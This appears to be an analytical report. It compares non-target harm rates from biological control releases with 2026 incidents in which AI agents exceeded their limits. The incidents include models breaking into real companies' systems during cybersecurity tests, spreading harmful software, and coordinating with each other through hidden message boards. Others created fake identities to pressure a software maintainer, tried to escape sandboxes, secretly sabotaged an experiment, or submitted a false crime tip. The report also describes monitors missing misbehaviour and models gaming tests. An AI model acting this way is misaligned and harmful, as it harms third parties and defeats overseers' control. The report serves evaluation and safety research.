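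Hinz and colleagues write that systematic surveys of the plants most at risk are still rare, and that records of attack too often depend on somebody noticing damage by chance. More than 20 years earlier, Simberloff and Stiling had made the same complaint in *How Risky is Biological Control?* (1996). They found that monitoring was least common far from the point of release, and that discovering harm usually took "a remarkable concatenation of events". The Platte thistle case fits that description, because the ecologists who measured the plant's decline in Nebraska were already studying its seed losses when the weevil arrived.

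Monitoring tends to stop when an agent succeeds, partly for lack of money. George Heimpel told Undark that it is much easier to get funding for something that is still a pest than for one that an agent has brought under control. But a successful agent runs short of its target, and that is when researchers could learn whether it can live on anything else.

Detecting a decline in a plant population takes several years of surveys, ideally including years when the agent is most numerous. Hinz and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: experiments that expose plants to the agent in its new country. The experiments so far have shown that predictions made before release were accurate or too cautious. But researchers choose plants they already expect the agent to attack, so these experiments are unlikely to reveal an attack on a plant nobody had considered.

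A mild attack may also get worse. Landcare Research warns that agents could adapt to plants they already attack, and that a warmer climate could make agents more numerous or let them reach new plants. Suckling and Sforza accept that minimal and minor impacts could be "a harbinger of future problems". They had information for only 19 mildly affected plants on whether the agent could sustain itself on them, and it reportedly could on 12.

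To show that an agent has made a species scarcer, biologists need to know how common the species was before the release, and sometimes they do not even know that it is there. *Making weed biological control predictable, safer and more effective* (Paynter, Fowler and Groenteman, 2017) describes a beetle that New Zealand released in 1981 against alligator weed. The beetle occasionally feeds on two relatives of the weed that botanists had not recognised as present in the country at the time of the release.

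Missing baselines can also lead people to blame an agent too readily. Biologists often cited Hawaii's koa bug as the victim of a parasitic fly released against a stink bug. When ecologists measured what was killing koa bugs, they found that the fly could wipe out some local populations but was a minor cause of death at many sites.

Even a good survey can miss a kind of harm that nobody knows to look for. In 1993 New Zealand released a sap-sucking insect, the broom psyllid, which carries a bacterium then unknown to science. Landcare Research reports concern that the psyllid, or other insects feeding on infected broom, could pass the bacterium to other plants. A survey limited to chewed leaves or psyllid colonies would not detect that spread.

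### Who did the counting

Most of the people who compiled these records work in biological control. Hariet Hinz works for CABI, a non-profit organisation with its own biological control programmes. CABI's development fund paid for part of her work on the global review. René Sforza works at the US Department of Agriculture's European Biological Control Laboratory.

These ties matter most where the compilers had to use their judgement. Hinz and colleagues could not always find out whether a plant had been tested before release. If tests of other agents on the same weed gave no clue, they assumed it was untested. They could therefore have recorded some false negatives as untested plants, so there may have been more than four false negatives. The evidence that those four did no serious harm is also mostly informal, since three of the four sources cited are personal communications from researchers.

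But the same team counted three agents whose responsibility was unproven, and found a higher worldwide rate than Suckling and Sforza had. They also drew on unpublished work that outsiders would have struggled to collect. Their critics have commitments too. Kayri Havens of the Chicago Botanic Garden, for example, has studied the threat the thistle weevils pose to Pitcher's thistle.

### Would anyone have noticed serious harm?

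Suckling and Sforza concede that most programmes lack follow-up studies, but they argue that an agent suppressing a native plant population would probably have been noticed. Hinz and colleagues agree, at least for the countries most active in weed control. Paynter and colleagues add that biologists have done a great deal of research on non-target attack in the past two decades, so major damage is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Simberloff and Stiling, however, argued that the small number of known cases is not evidence of safety when so few people are looking.

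The supporters' argument is reasonable for a common plant in a country with plenty of botanists, but weaker for a rare plant in a remote place. People may also notice a decline without working out its cause. Giant silk moths are among the most conspicuous insects in North America, but Boettner and colleagues did not publish their experiments on the fly released against the gypsy moth until 2000, about half a century after the silk moths seemed to decline. Hajek and colleagues write that researchers have seldom properly evaluated how agents released against insects affect other species.

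Havens, Jolls and colleagues (2019), in *Risks and Rewards*, tested the supporters' case by re-examining the studies behind two favourable reviews, including Suckling and Sforza's. They concluded that both reviews had overstated their findings. Most of the studies had too little data or were not designed to measure how agents affected the survival and reproduction of weeds and other plants.

Chicago Botanic Garden's *How Often Do Biocontrol Agents Get the Job Done?* reports that, of more than 425 papers, fewer than 3 per cent (about a dozen) both had an adequate design for detecting a decline in the weed and found a statistically measurable effect on it.

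The 3 per cent figure measures whether agents work, not how often they attack non-target species. It does not mean that 97 per cent of agents failed, because it combines two conditions, and the remainder includes badly designed studies as well as good ones that found no effect. Chicago Botanic Garden also claims that the insects often leave the weed undamaged and attack beneficial plants instead, but the figure cannot support that claim.

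The broader criticism by Havens and colleagues is harder to dismiss. If most studies could not have measured harm to other plants, Suckling and Sforza's finding that 91.6 per cent of agents had no recorded impact on those plants is weak evidence that the agents did them no harm.

In *Comment on Havens and Colleagues (2019)*, Hinz and four co-authors replied that the review should not have excluded every post-release study without experimental controls. Controlled studies usually cover only one or a few sites, while monitoring a large area for more than ten years can show what an agent does to a weed even without comparison sites. This argument is strong when a weed collapses wherever the agent arrives, but weaker when a native plant declines slowly, because drought or grazing could also cause the decline.

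### Correcting for missed attacks

New Zealand has probably looked harder for non-target attack than any other country, so its record gives some idea of how much others miss. Eight of the 50 weed agents it had released by 2008 (16 per cent) have attacked non-target plants. But researchers had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and eight of 33 is 24 per cent. Paynter and colleagues doubt that New Zealand's plants are unusually vulnerable, so they attribute the gap between this figure and lower worldwide rates to greater sampling effort. Five of the eight attack native plants, though none has done more than minor damage to them.

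Dividing by the number of agents surveyed instead of the number released multiplies New Zealand's rate by 50/33, or about 1.5. The same factor would raise the worldwide rate from 13.1 per cent to about 20 per cent.

This calculation assumes that unsurveyed agents attack other plants as often as surveyed ones do. It also assumes that the rest of the world has surveyed about two-thirds of its agents, and as carefully as New Zealand has. The true share is probably lower, in which case the factor is too small. The calculation also assumes that only surveys discover attacks, but many records come from chance observations, so in this respect the factor is too large.

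Some of the unsurveyed agents may no longer have existed in New Zealand. Suckling and Sforza report that about 36 per cent of the country's weed agents failed to establish. That would be 18 of the 50, close to the 17 that went unsurveyed. If researchers skipped mainly the agents that had died out, 24 per cent is the rate among established agents, and the gap between 16 and 24 per cent is no evidence of missed attacks. Worldwide, the rate among established agents is about 18 per cent, close to the "corrected" 20. Adjusting for both establishment and detection could therefore make the same correction twice.

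The New Zealand sample is also small. Given chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13 to 41 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure only illustrates how much missed attacks could matter.

### What chance alone allows

Even if people had recorded every attack, the rate among 457 agents would be an imperfect guide to the next one. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. If researchers could draw many samples of agents at random and calculate an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson formula works well for rare events:

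limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of agents and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For any attack by weed agents, p is 60/457, or 0.1313. The term z²/2n is 0.0042, the part after the ± sign is 0.0312 and the divisor is 1.0084, so the limits are 0.103 and 0.165, or about 10 and 17 per cent. For Suckling and Sforza's four harmful agents out of 512, the interval is about 0.3 to 2.0 per cent.

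The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are very few cases. For the two agents in 457 that Hinz and colleagues name, it gives a lower limit below zero.

A Wilson interval accounts only for chance. It treats the agents as independent draws from a large group of similar agents, but three of the four harmful ones are weevils released against thistles in North America, which is closer to one repeated mistake than three separate pieces of evidence. The interval also combines agents chosen in 1900 with agents chosen in 2000, although the rate of sustained attack has fallen sharply over that time.

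The reviewers' figure of 60 in 457 covers only direct attack in the countries where people released the agents. *Risks of biological control for conservation purposes* lists three other risks that the figure leaves out: indirect effects, spread to new areas and changes in an agent's relationships with other species.

A narrow interval can be especially misleading when few people have looked for harm. Hajek and colleagues cite a world review by Kenis and colleagues that found measured harm to native biodiversity from eight biological control agents. More than 2,000 agents have been released against insects and other arthropods, so the interval for the share with measured harm is roughly 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. That is narrower than the interval for weed agents, although the evidence is much worse. The formula counts every agent without a documented effect as harmless, whether or not anybody checked.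 Lynch and Thomas's upper estimate, 11 per cent of introductions, is far above the interval.

### A record with no failures

None of the ten mites released against weeds up to 2008 has a record of non-target attack. Their observed rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above that. By the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in n cases, the true rate is unlikely to be more than about 3/n.

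The rule estimates the highest rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. If each agent has a probability p of attacking, the chance that none of n agents attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For ten mites, the rule gives an upper limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent, because the approximation is rough for small numbers.

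None of the 33 agents surveyed in New Zealand has done more than minor damage, which puts the upper limit for the rate of serious harm at about 9 per cent. This is the best-monitored record in the world, but it covers far too few agents to confirm by itself that fewer than 1 per cent do serious harm. Confirming that would take about 300 well-surveyed agents with no case of serious harm.

The same rule applies to laboratory tests. New Zealand researchers use roughly 30 replicates for each test plant. If each replicate is one larva and none survives, the true survival rate could still be about 10 per cent. Paynter and colleagues think current numbers are probably adequate, because New Zealand's agents have attacked only plants on which larval survival was at least 34 per cent of that on the weed. If 80 per cent of larvae survive on the weed, a test needs to detect survival of about 27 per cent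 on the other plant, and a test with 30 larvae would almost certainly do so.

### How a small rate adds up

Even a risk of four in 512, or about 0.8 per cent per agent, becomes substantial over 100 releases of different agents. If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the 100 agents harms a population is (508/512)¹⁰⁰, or about 46 per cent, so the chance of at least one population-level harm is about 54 per cent. The ends of the Wilson interval give a range of 26 to 87 per cent. At the recent pace of about 50 new weed agents a decade, releasing 100 agents would take roughly 20 years.

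The risks are not fully independent. When several agents share a flaw, such as feeding on thistles on a continent with many native thistle species, harm comes in clusters. Clustering lowers the chance that any of the 100 agents is harmful, but raises the number of harmful agents when there are any. The historical rate may also be too high for new agents, because all four harmful agents were first released by 1990, before most of the improvements in testing had taken effect.

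Proving that the risk had become small enough to ignore would be hard. For 100 agents to have only a 5 per cent chance of causing any population-level harm, the risk per agent would have to be about one in 2,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low would take nearly 6,000 agents without a single case of such harm, more than 11 times the number released against weeds by 2012.

### Estimates for weed agents

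The table applies these methods to the worldwide weed record and gives each rate as a share of agents released. The interval for population-level harm runs from the lower limit for two agents in 457 to the upper limit for four in 512. The table has no rows for agents released against insects, because nobody has counted those agents' sustained attacks worldwide and the interval for serious harm would look far more certain than it is.

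| Outcome | Recorded rate | 95% Wilson interval | Rate multiplied by 50/33 (illustrative) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any attack on native or useful plants | 13.1% (60 of 457) | 10–17% | 20% | Mild attacks often go unrecorded where nobody carries out surveys |
| Sustained attack | 3.9% (18 of 457) | 2.5–6.1% | 6% | Few people check whether an agent is living on other plants away from its target |
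| Population-level harm | 0.4–0.8% (2 of 457 to 4 of 512) | 0.1–2.0% | 0.7–1.2% | Few plant populations were measured before release, and reviewers disagree about which agents qualify |

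## How often have AI agents acted outside their limits, and is the comparison fair?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, so it can work through a long task on its own. Before releasing one, developers usually test it in a closed-off computer system and keep a log of each session, or run.

In one developer's cybersecurity tests, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations in about one run in 23,500. When the developer recreated the conditions behind these break-ins, one model did something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of runs. The second figure applies only to those recreated conditions, so it is not an overall rate. Neither figure is comparable with the 13 per cent of weed agents that have attacked native or useful plants.

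### Six runs out of 141,006

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of these affected the same organisation, so the company counts three incidents.

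The model's task in each test was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access. But the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its fictional target, found a real company with nearly the same name, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The connection was already open, so the models had not escaped from anything, according to a correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

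The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look, so whether the models exceeded their limits depends on what the testers meant. Likewise, a released insect's intended reach exists only in the minds of the people who release it.

### Why a wider search gave a much lower rate

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added one case. The July review had missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while gathering logs for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one of these runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session going, and it eventually broke into a third party's system.

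The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions, tests unrelated to security and the logs of AI agents working for other AI agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, across seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, a rate roughly 2,900 times lower, even though the number of break-ins had gone up. The wider search mostly added sessions in which such a break-in could hardly have happened, since fewer than 2 per cent of the transcripts showed a possible sign of internet access. Adding thousands of releases in countries where the biological control agent had nothing to eat but the target weed would lower the rate in the weed record in the same way. The two AI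 rates also use different units, runs and transcripts, and a run in which one AI agent hands work to others can leave several transcripts.

The July denominator is more useful but still flawed. It leaves out the runs that staff found in August, and it includes every run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did. The best denominator would be the number of runs on wrongly connected machines, which Anthropic did not report in July.

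The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval for the July rate of about one in 51,000 to one in 11,000. This interval is far too narrow because the runs were not independent. All seven break-ins happened in tests built by the same firm. Four involved the same model, the same test and the same coincidence of names, and the January run got online by the same route as the research model's run.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline as intended. If the company had run the faulty tests ten times as often, there might have been dozens of incidents. The rate therefore depends heavily on how often people repeated one mistake, as it did with the thistle weevils in North America.

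### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. The testers deliberately gave every run real internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to find out the most the models could do.

In 10 of the 122 runs (8.2 per cent), an AI agent acted against real people or organisations without the testers' authorisation. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases it was narrowly avoided.

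The rate is about 1,900 times the one from Anthropic's July review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten recorded cases to Mythos 5, in 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for the other, in 35 runs. The remaining five models had no recorded cases in 44 runs, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

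Counted by model, the AISI rate is two in seven, or 29 per cent. The 8 and 29 per cent figures differ for the same reason that counts by release and by agent differ, but counting by model has an extra weakness because a model may run millions of times. If each run carried an independent one-in-23,500 chance of a break-in, a model with 141,006 runs would have a better than 99 per cent chance of at least one. With enough use, the rate per model would approach 100 per cent even if no model became more dangerous. Most weed agents have been released only a few times each, so the 13 per cent has no good counterpart for AI agents.

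The ten AISI runs were not independent either. One AI agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made it seem that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but reports that some runs went wrong even with the correct instructions.

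### What happened when the conditions were recreated

For its September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated internet and set its models tasks they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. It measured how often each model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. In a test of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82 per cent of the time. Two later models did so less often, Opus 5 at 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 at 33 per cent.

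The tiny rate in the logs and the large rate in the simulation fit together if we split the rate per run into two parts:

chance of harm per run = chance that the run has the triggering conditions × chance of harm given those conditions

If a model does harm in 80 per cent of the runs where the conditions arise, the July rate implies that they arose in about one run in 19,000. If it does harm in 30 per cent, they arose in about one in 7,000. These figures are only illustrative, because the real incidents involved a mixture of models and the simulation did not match their circumstances exactly. But they show that a model can have a very low rate of harm per run and still do harm nearly every time it gets the opportunity. Disconnecting the machines makes those opportunities rarer but does not change how often the model does harm when it gets one.

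| Count | Runs with harmful or unsanctioned action | Rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review of cybersecurity tests | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 | An unknown share of machines online by mistake |
| September search of all kinds of logs | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million | Usually no sign of internet access |
| UK government tests, seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | Real internet access in every run |
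| UK government tests, Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 | 21% | Same |
| Simulation, Mythos 5 | — | 82% | Simulated internet, no permitted solution |
| Simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | — | 31% and 33% | Same |

The 82 per cent comes from scenarios run by an automated auditor that actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably have given lower rates. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Anthropic does not know how often conditions like those in the scenarios arise in ordinary use.

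The rate also changes with the scenario. In coding tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its confinement, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. The assessment names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70 per cent, for the older Sonnet 4.6. In a simplified version of the OpenAI incident, none of eight production models carried out the attack. A variant that researchers deliberately trained in a way that encouraged cheating carried it out in 38 per cent of runs.

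Even a short notice can make a model much less likely to exceed its limits. Researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 log from around the time it found the real company, and the model acted against that company in about 69 per cent of replays, mostly by reading pages or data. Adding a notice from the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 per cent, and adding a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

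A reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. How often an AI agent will do harm when it can is less stable than an insect's fundamental host range, which biologists can treat as more or less fixed.

### OpenAI's incident and the milder cases

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July incident but does not include the total number of runs, so it does not provide a rate. During cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

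The AI agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a place to leave each other messages and began sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. One hesitated to attack an outside company, then went ahead after another posted "GO". Some refused to take part. OpenAI has not published the number of runs, and a rate per run would in any case treat joint behaviour as many separate decisions.

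The incident does provide good evidence about what sets off this behaviour. Before it, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 (22 per cent) made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the AI agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Anthropic and AISI also found trouble where a task had no permitted solution, or seemed to have none, so impossible tasks were probably an important trigger in all three organisations' tests.

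Restrictions can lower the risk considerably. OpenAI later found in testing that the instructions and software used for the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise its infrastructure more than 100-fold.

Milder cases became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

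Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) describes one of these cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of making up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On 18 July it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia.

The four categories of behaviour don't give a rate either, because they don't count runs. But they suggest that mild overreach is more common than seven runs in 481 million, a total that covers only unauthorised access to other people's systems. The weed record also understates mild overreach.

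### Would the developers notice?

AI developers can log nearly everything an AI agent does and replay it later, which is a great advantage over ecologists, who cannot rerun the arrival of *Rhinocyllus* in Nebraska.

The logs only help if somebody reads them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic itself did not find the January incident until August. Anthropic's tests of one monitoring system were also discouraging. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated, and about 50 per cent when researchers hid that reasoning.

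Even a full log can be hard to interpret. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. By September Anthropic had changed its mind. When researchers replayed the log, the model usually carried on attacking, so its stopping may have been luck. The company now blames the models' recklessness and their habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue the task, as well as the open connection.

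### Where the comparison holds

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI do not compare their AI agents with released insects, so the comparison is an argument by analogy and must be judged on its merits.

The main similarity is that people test both kinds of agent in confinement and then let them act in places too varied to test in full. Testers have to choose a sample of situations and hope it includes the important ones. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Similarly, in the weed record, 58 of the 132 cases of attack were on plants that nobody had put on the test list.

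A few agents also account for most of the incidents in both records. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued, and 18 weed agents caused all 43 cases of sustained attack.

However, the biological rates describe what agents did after release, while the AI break-ins happened during tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The closest biological counterpart to the break-ins is the rabbit virus that escaped from Wardang Island during its trial, rather than a weevil that fed on native thistles after release.

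There are cases from ordinary use, but a single case is weak evidence of how often this happens. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI agent that proposed a change to public software. When a man rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

### Where it breaks down

People can stop an AI agent, which no government could have done with the cactus moth. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the first alert, and OpenAI quarantined the research model. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training and testing.

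The strongest objection to the comparison is that developers can stop an AI agent, whereas much of the caution in biological control comes from the fact that releases are irreversible. But developers can only act once somebody has noticed a problem. An OpenAI team saw early signs in late May, and the company began stopping the runs on 19 July. Stopping a run also does not recover deleted records or stolen passwords. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, other people can keep running their copies whatever the developer decides, which is much closer to classical biological control.

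AI agents do not ordinarily reproduce. A run ends when its time or computing budget is used up, but the material it leaves behind can outlast it. In early July, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the system that the AI agents had been using for messages. This wiped the messages, though the staff did not fully understand what they were. Within days, other AI agents had set up a new message board.

The numbers are also on very different scales. People made 1,517 releases of weed agents in 145 years, while one company's search covered about 481 million transcripts. A behaviour too rare to matter among biological control releases could occur every day in a widely used AI agent.

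AI agents also change quickly because people retrain them, so a rate measured on one model may be out of date when the next version appears, whereas a beetle's record stays useful for decades. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one of them on tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake. The later Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in the simulation less than half as often as Mythos 5.

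Unlike an insect in a cage, an AI agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues placed AI agents in a simulated AI company and gave them a reason to object to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in 12 of the 20 it wrote that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and 4 of the other 8, but 20 runs are too few to show whether suspecting a test made any difference. Lynch and colleagues also warn against generalising from these rates, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures.

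People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, and so look safer than it is. In the Mythos 5 break-in, however, the model's reasoning treated the real internet as a simulation, despite evidence that it was real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. A test can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it, and nobody has an equivalent of New Zealand's scoring method for converting laboratory results into predictions.

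### Tested specialists or early generalists?

A developer looking for a reassuring base rate would compare AI agents with modern weed-control agents, which are thoroughly tested specialists. Of those first released from 1991 to 2008, about 10 per cent have attacked native or useful plants, and 1 per cent have caused sustained attacks. A critic would choose the early generalists, such as the ten snail and vertebrate species established in Hawaii, five of which attacked native or beneficial species.

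The developer could point out that AI agents undergo extensive testing, and that those in Anthropic's four incidents pursued only the assigned task. If they are like specialists, most overreach should fall close to the task, just as most weed-control agents that attacked other plants attacked relatives of the target. Opus 4.7 fits this pattern, because the company it attacked had nearly the same name as its target. The other cases fit less well, because Mythos 5's software ran on the systems of organisations unrelated to its task, and Hugging Face was not the target of OpenAI's tests.

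A specialist insect is safe mainly because it cannot live on most plants, however hungry it gets. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable limit on what it can do, which is also a deeper problem with the developer's choice. The same model can write software, search for passwords and invent people to deceive a stranger. Developers value that breadth, much as early importers valued an agent that could eat many things.

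An AI agent with a narrow task and few permissions is a specialist only because of what it can reach. The cactus moth was a specialist in Australia in the same sense, because there were no native prickly pears there for it to attack. OpenAI's models were also supposed to be unable to reach anything outside their task.

The early generalists are therefore the closer match for the range of things an AI agent could affect. If the comparison holds, it will be hard to list in advance what an agent might harm, and a clean result on one kind of task will be weak evidence about another. The comparison does not imply that half of all AI agents will do harm. The rate for early generalists comes from only ten species, with a Wilson interval of 24 to 76 per cent, and AI agents can be switched off, whereas released snails could not.

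A thoroughly tested generalist would be the best comparison for an AI agent, but biological control has little experience with those. After generalists did damage, most biologists chose more specialized agents, so they never had to find out how well testing could make a generalist safe. Developers' own logs are a better source than any group of insects for the rate at which AI agents exceed their limits, provided that the developers publish how many runs gave the agent an opportunity to do harm.

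## What should testing of AI agents before deployment take from this record?

AI developers can borrow several testing practices from biological control almost unchanged. They should test the version they will release, check the containment before each test, and keep counting how often the agent exceeds its intended reach after release. But biologists' main advantage is that related plants tend to share enemies, so they can learn about hundreds of untested plants from a few dozen tested ones. Nobody has found a similar rule for the situations an AI agent may meet.

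### Situations nobody tested

Most of the unpredicted attacks by agents released against weeds were on plants that nobody had tested. The break-ins by Anthropic's models also happened in conditions the company had never tested, with signs of both simulation and reality and no permitted solution. The company has since added a test with those conditions, and thinks other gaps in its testing probably remain.

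Earlier tests had given some warning of the break-ins by showing milder forms of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way into price-fixing in a business exercise after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' passwords and keys. The break-ins therefore most resemble the 21 cases in the weed record where people had reason to expect an attack but underestimated its extent. A longer list of tests alone would not have corrected that. Somebody also had to ask how bad a known fault could become in worse conditions.

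Adding a missing test also achieves less for an AI model than for an insect. A beetle doesn't change when researchers add sunflower to its test list, but a developer that finds a failure will usually train the next model to avoid it, and that model may learn to pass the test while keeping the underlying fault. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this complaint about companies' published alignment scores, since it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Developers can keep some test situations out of training, as Anthropic did with one test of biased reasoning, but they need new ones once they start fixing the failures they find there.

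### Putting test situations in order

In the centrifugal method, researchers test an insect on the target's closest relatives first, then on more distant ones. This works because they can measure relatedness without testing the insect, and because attacks become rarer as relatedness falls. An AI tester would need another measure of distance with the same two properties.

Testers could order their tests by how many conditions differ from ordinary work. They would start with the log of a normal task in which the AI agent stayed within its limits. They would then list conditions that might matter, such as whether the task has a permitted solution, whether the instructions state the limits, whether the agent can reach real systems, and whether other AI agents are present. The first round of tests would change one condition at a time, the second would change two, and so on.

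The tools for this already exist. Anthropic investigated its incidents by restarting models from a chosen point in a log with edited evidence. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, with new safeguards added. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Both companies started from known failures, whereas this scheme would start from ordinary work and search outwards for new failures.

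With 20 yes-or-no conditions, the first ring would contain 20 situations and the second 190. Adding the original makes 211, and replaying each 30 times would take 6,330 runs, less than 5 per cent of the number Anthropic reviewed in July. The third ring would add another 1,140 situations, and there are more than a million combinations in all. Testers could therefore run two full rings around each of several ordinary tasks, but could only sample the situations further out. Thirty replays would also give only a rough estimate of risk. By the rule of three, a situation with no failures in 30 replays could still have a true failure rate of about 10 per cent.

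The main weakness of the scheme is that distance may not predict behaviour. In the Opus 4.7 replays, removing one firm operator instruction is a single step, but it would raise the rate of action against the real company from zero to about 69 per cent. Closely related plants have similar chemistry because they share ancestors, but a model may respond very differently to two situations that differ in only one listed condition. Finding no problems in the second ring is therefore weak evidence about the third, and testers have no natural place to stop. The exercise that Anthropic had never tried differed from ordinary work in at least two ways, so a developer that stopped after the first ring would have missed it.

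The list would also contain only conditions somebody had thought of. Few testers would have included a fictional target that shares its name with a real company. Testers could add situations drawn at random from real use, just as Wapshere added unrelated "safeguard" species to his plant lists.

Researchers could test the ordering with fairly little work by drawing up the conditions from one developer's incidents and checking which rings other developers' incidents fall in. If most fell in the first two rings, the scheme would be worth using. If they were scattered, counting conditions would be no better than picking situations at random.

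### Testing the version people will use

The gorse pod moths that New Zealand released included a Portuguese stock that nobody had tested. AI developers have more ways to release an untested version, because they retrain their models, connect them to new tools, and switch safeguards on and off.

The model versions in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were probably more dangerous than the ones it sold, because they ran without the filters that come with its public models. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July, and that a filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

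A released system can also have weaker protection than its developer believes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on Anthropic's latest risk assessment, reports that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a filter relevant to its rating for chemical and biological weapons. Presumably people used the less protected version during those months.

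Developers still have good reason to test a model without its safeguards, even if they will never release it that way. Such a test shows what could happen if the safeguards fail or somebody steals the model, much as a starvation test shows what an insect can eat when it has no choice. It makes sense to test the model both with and without safeguards and report the results separately, so that nobody mistakes one for the other.

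The harder problem is that an AI product has no final version, so a developer would have to repeat its tests whenever it retrained the model, gave it new tools or removed a filter. Repeating every test after every small change is impractical, so somebody has to decide which changes are small enough to ignore. The English and Portuguese moths also show how such a judgment can go wrong, because they appeared to be the same species.

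### Behaviour in confinement

Biologists know that cage tests usually overstate what an insect will attack, so they can discount an alarming result. AI tests may make the more dangerous error of understating the harm a model will do, if models behave well because they detect that they are being tested.

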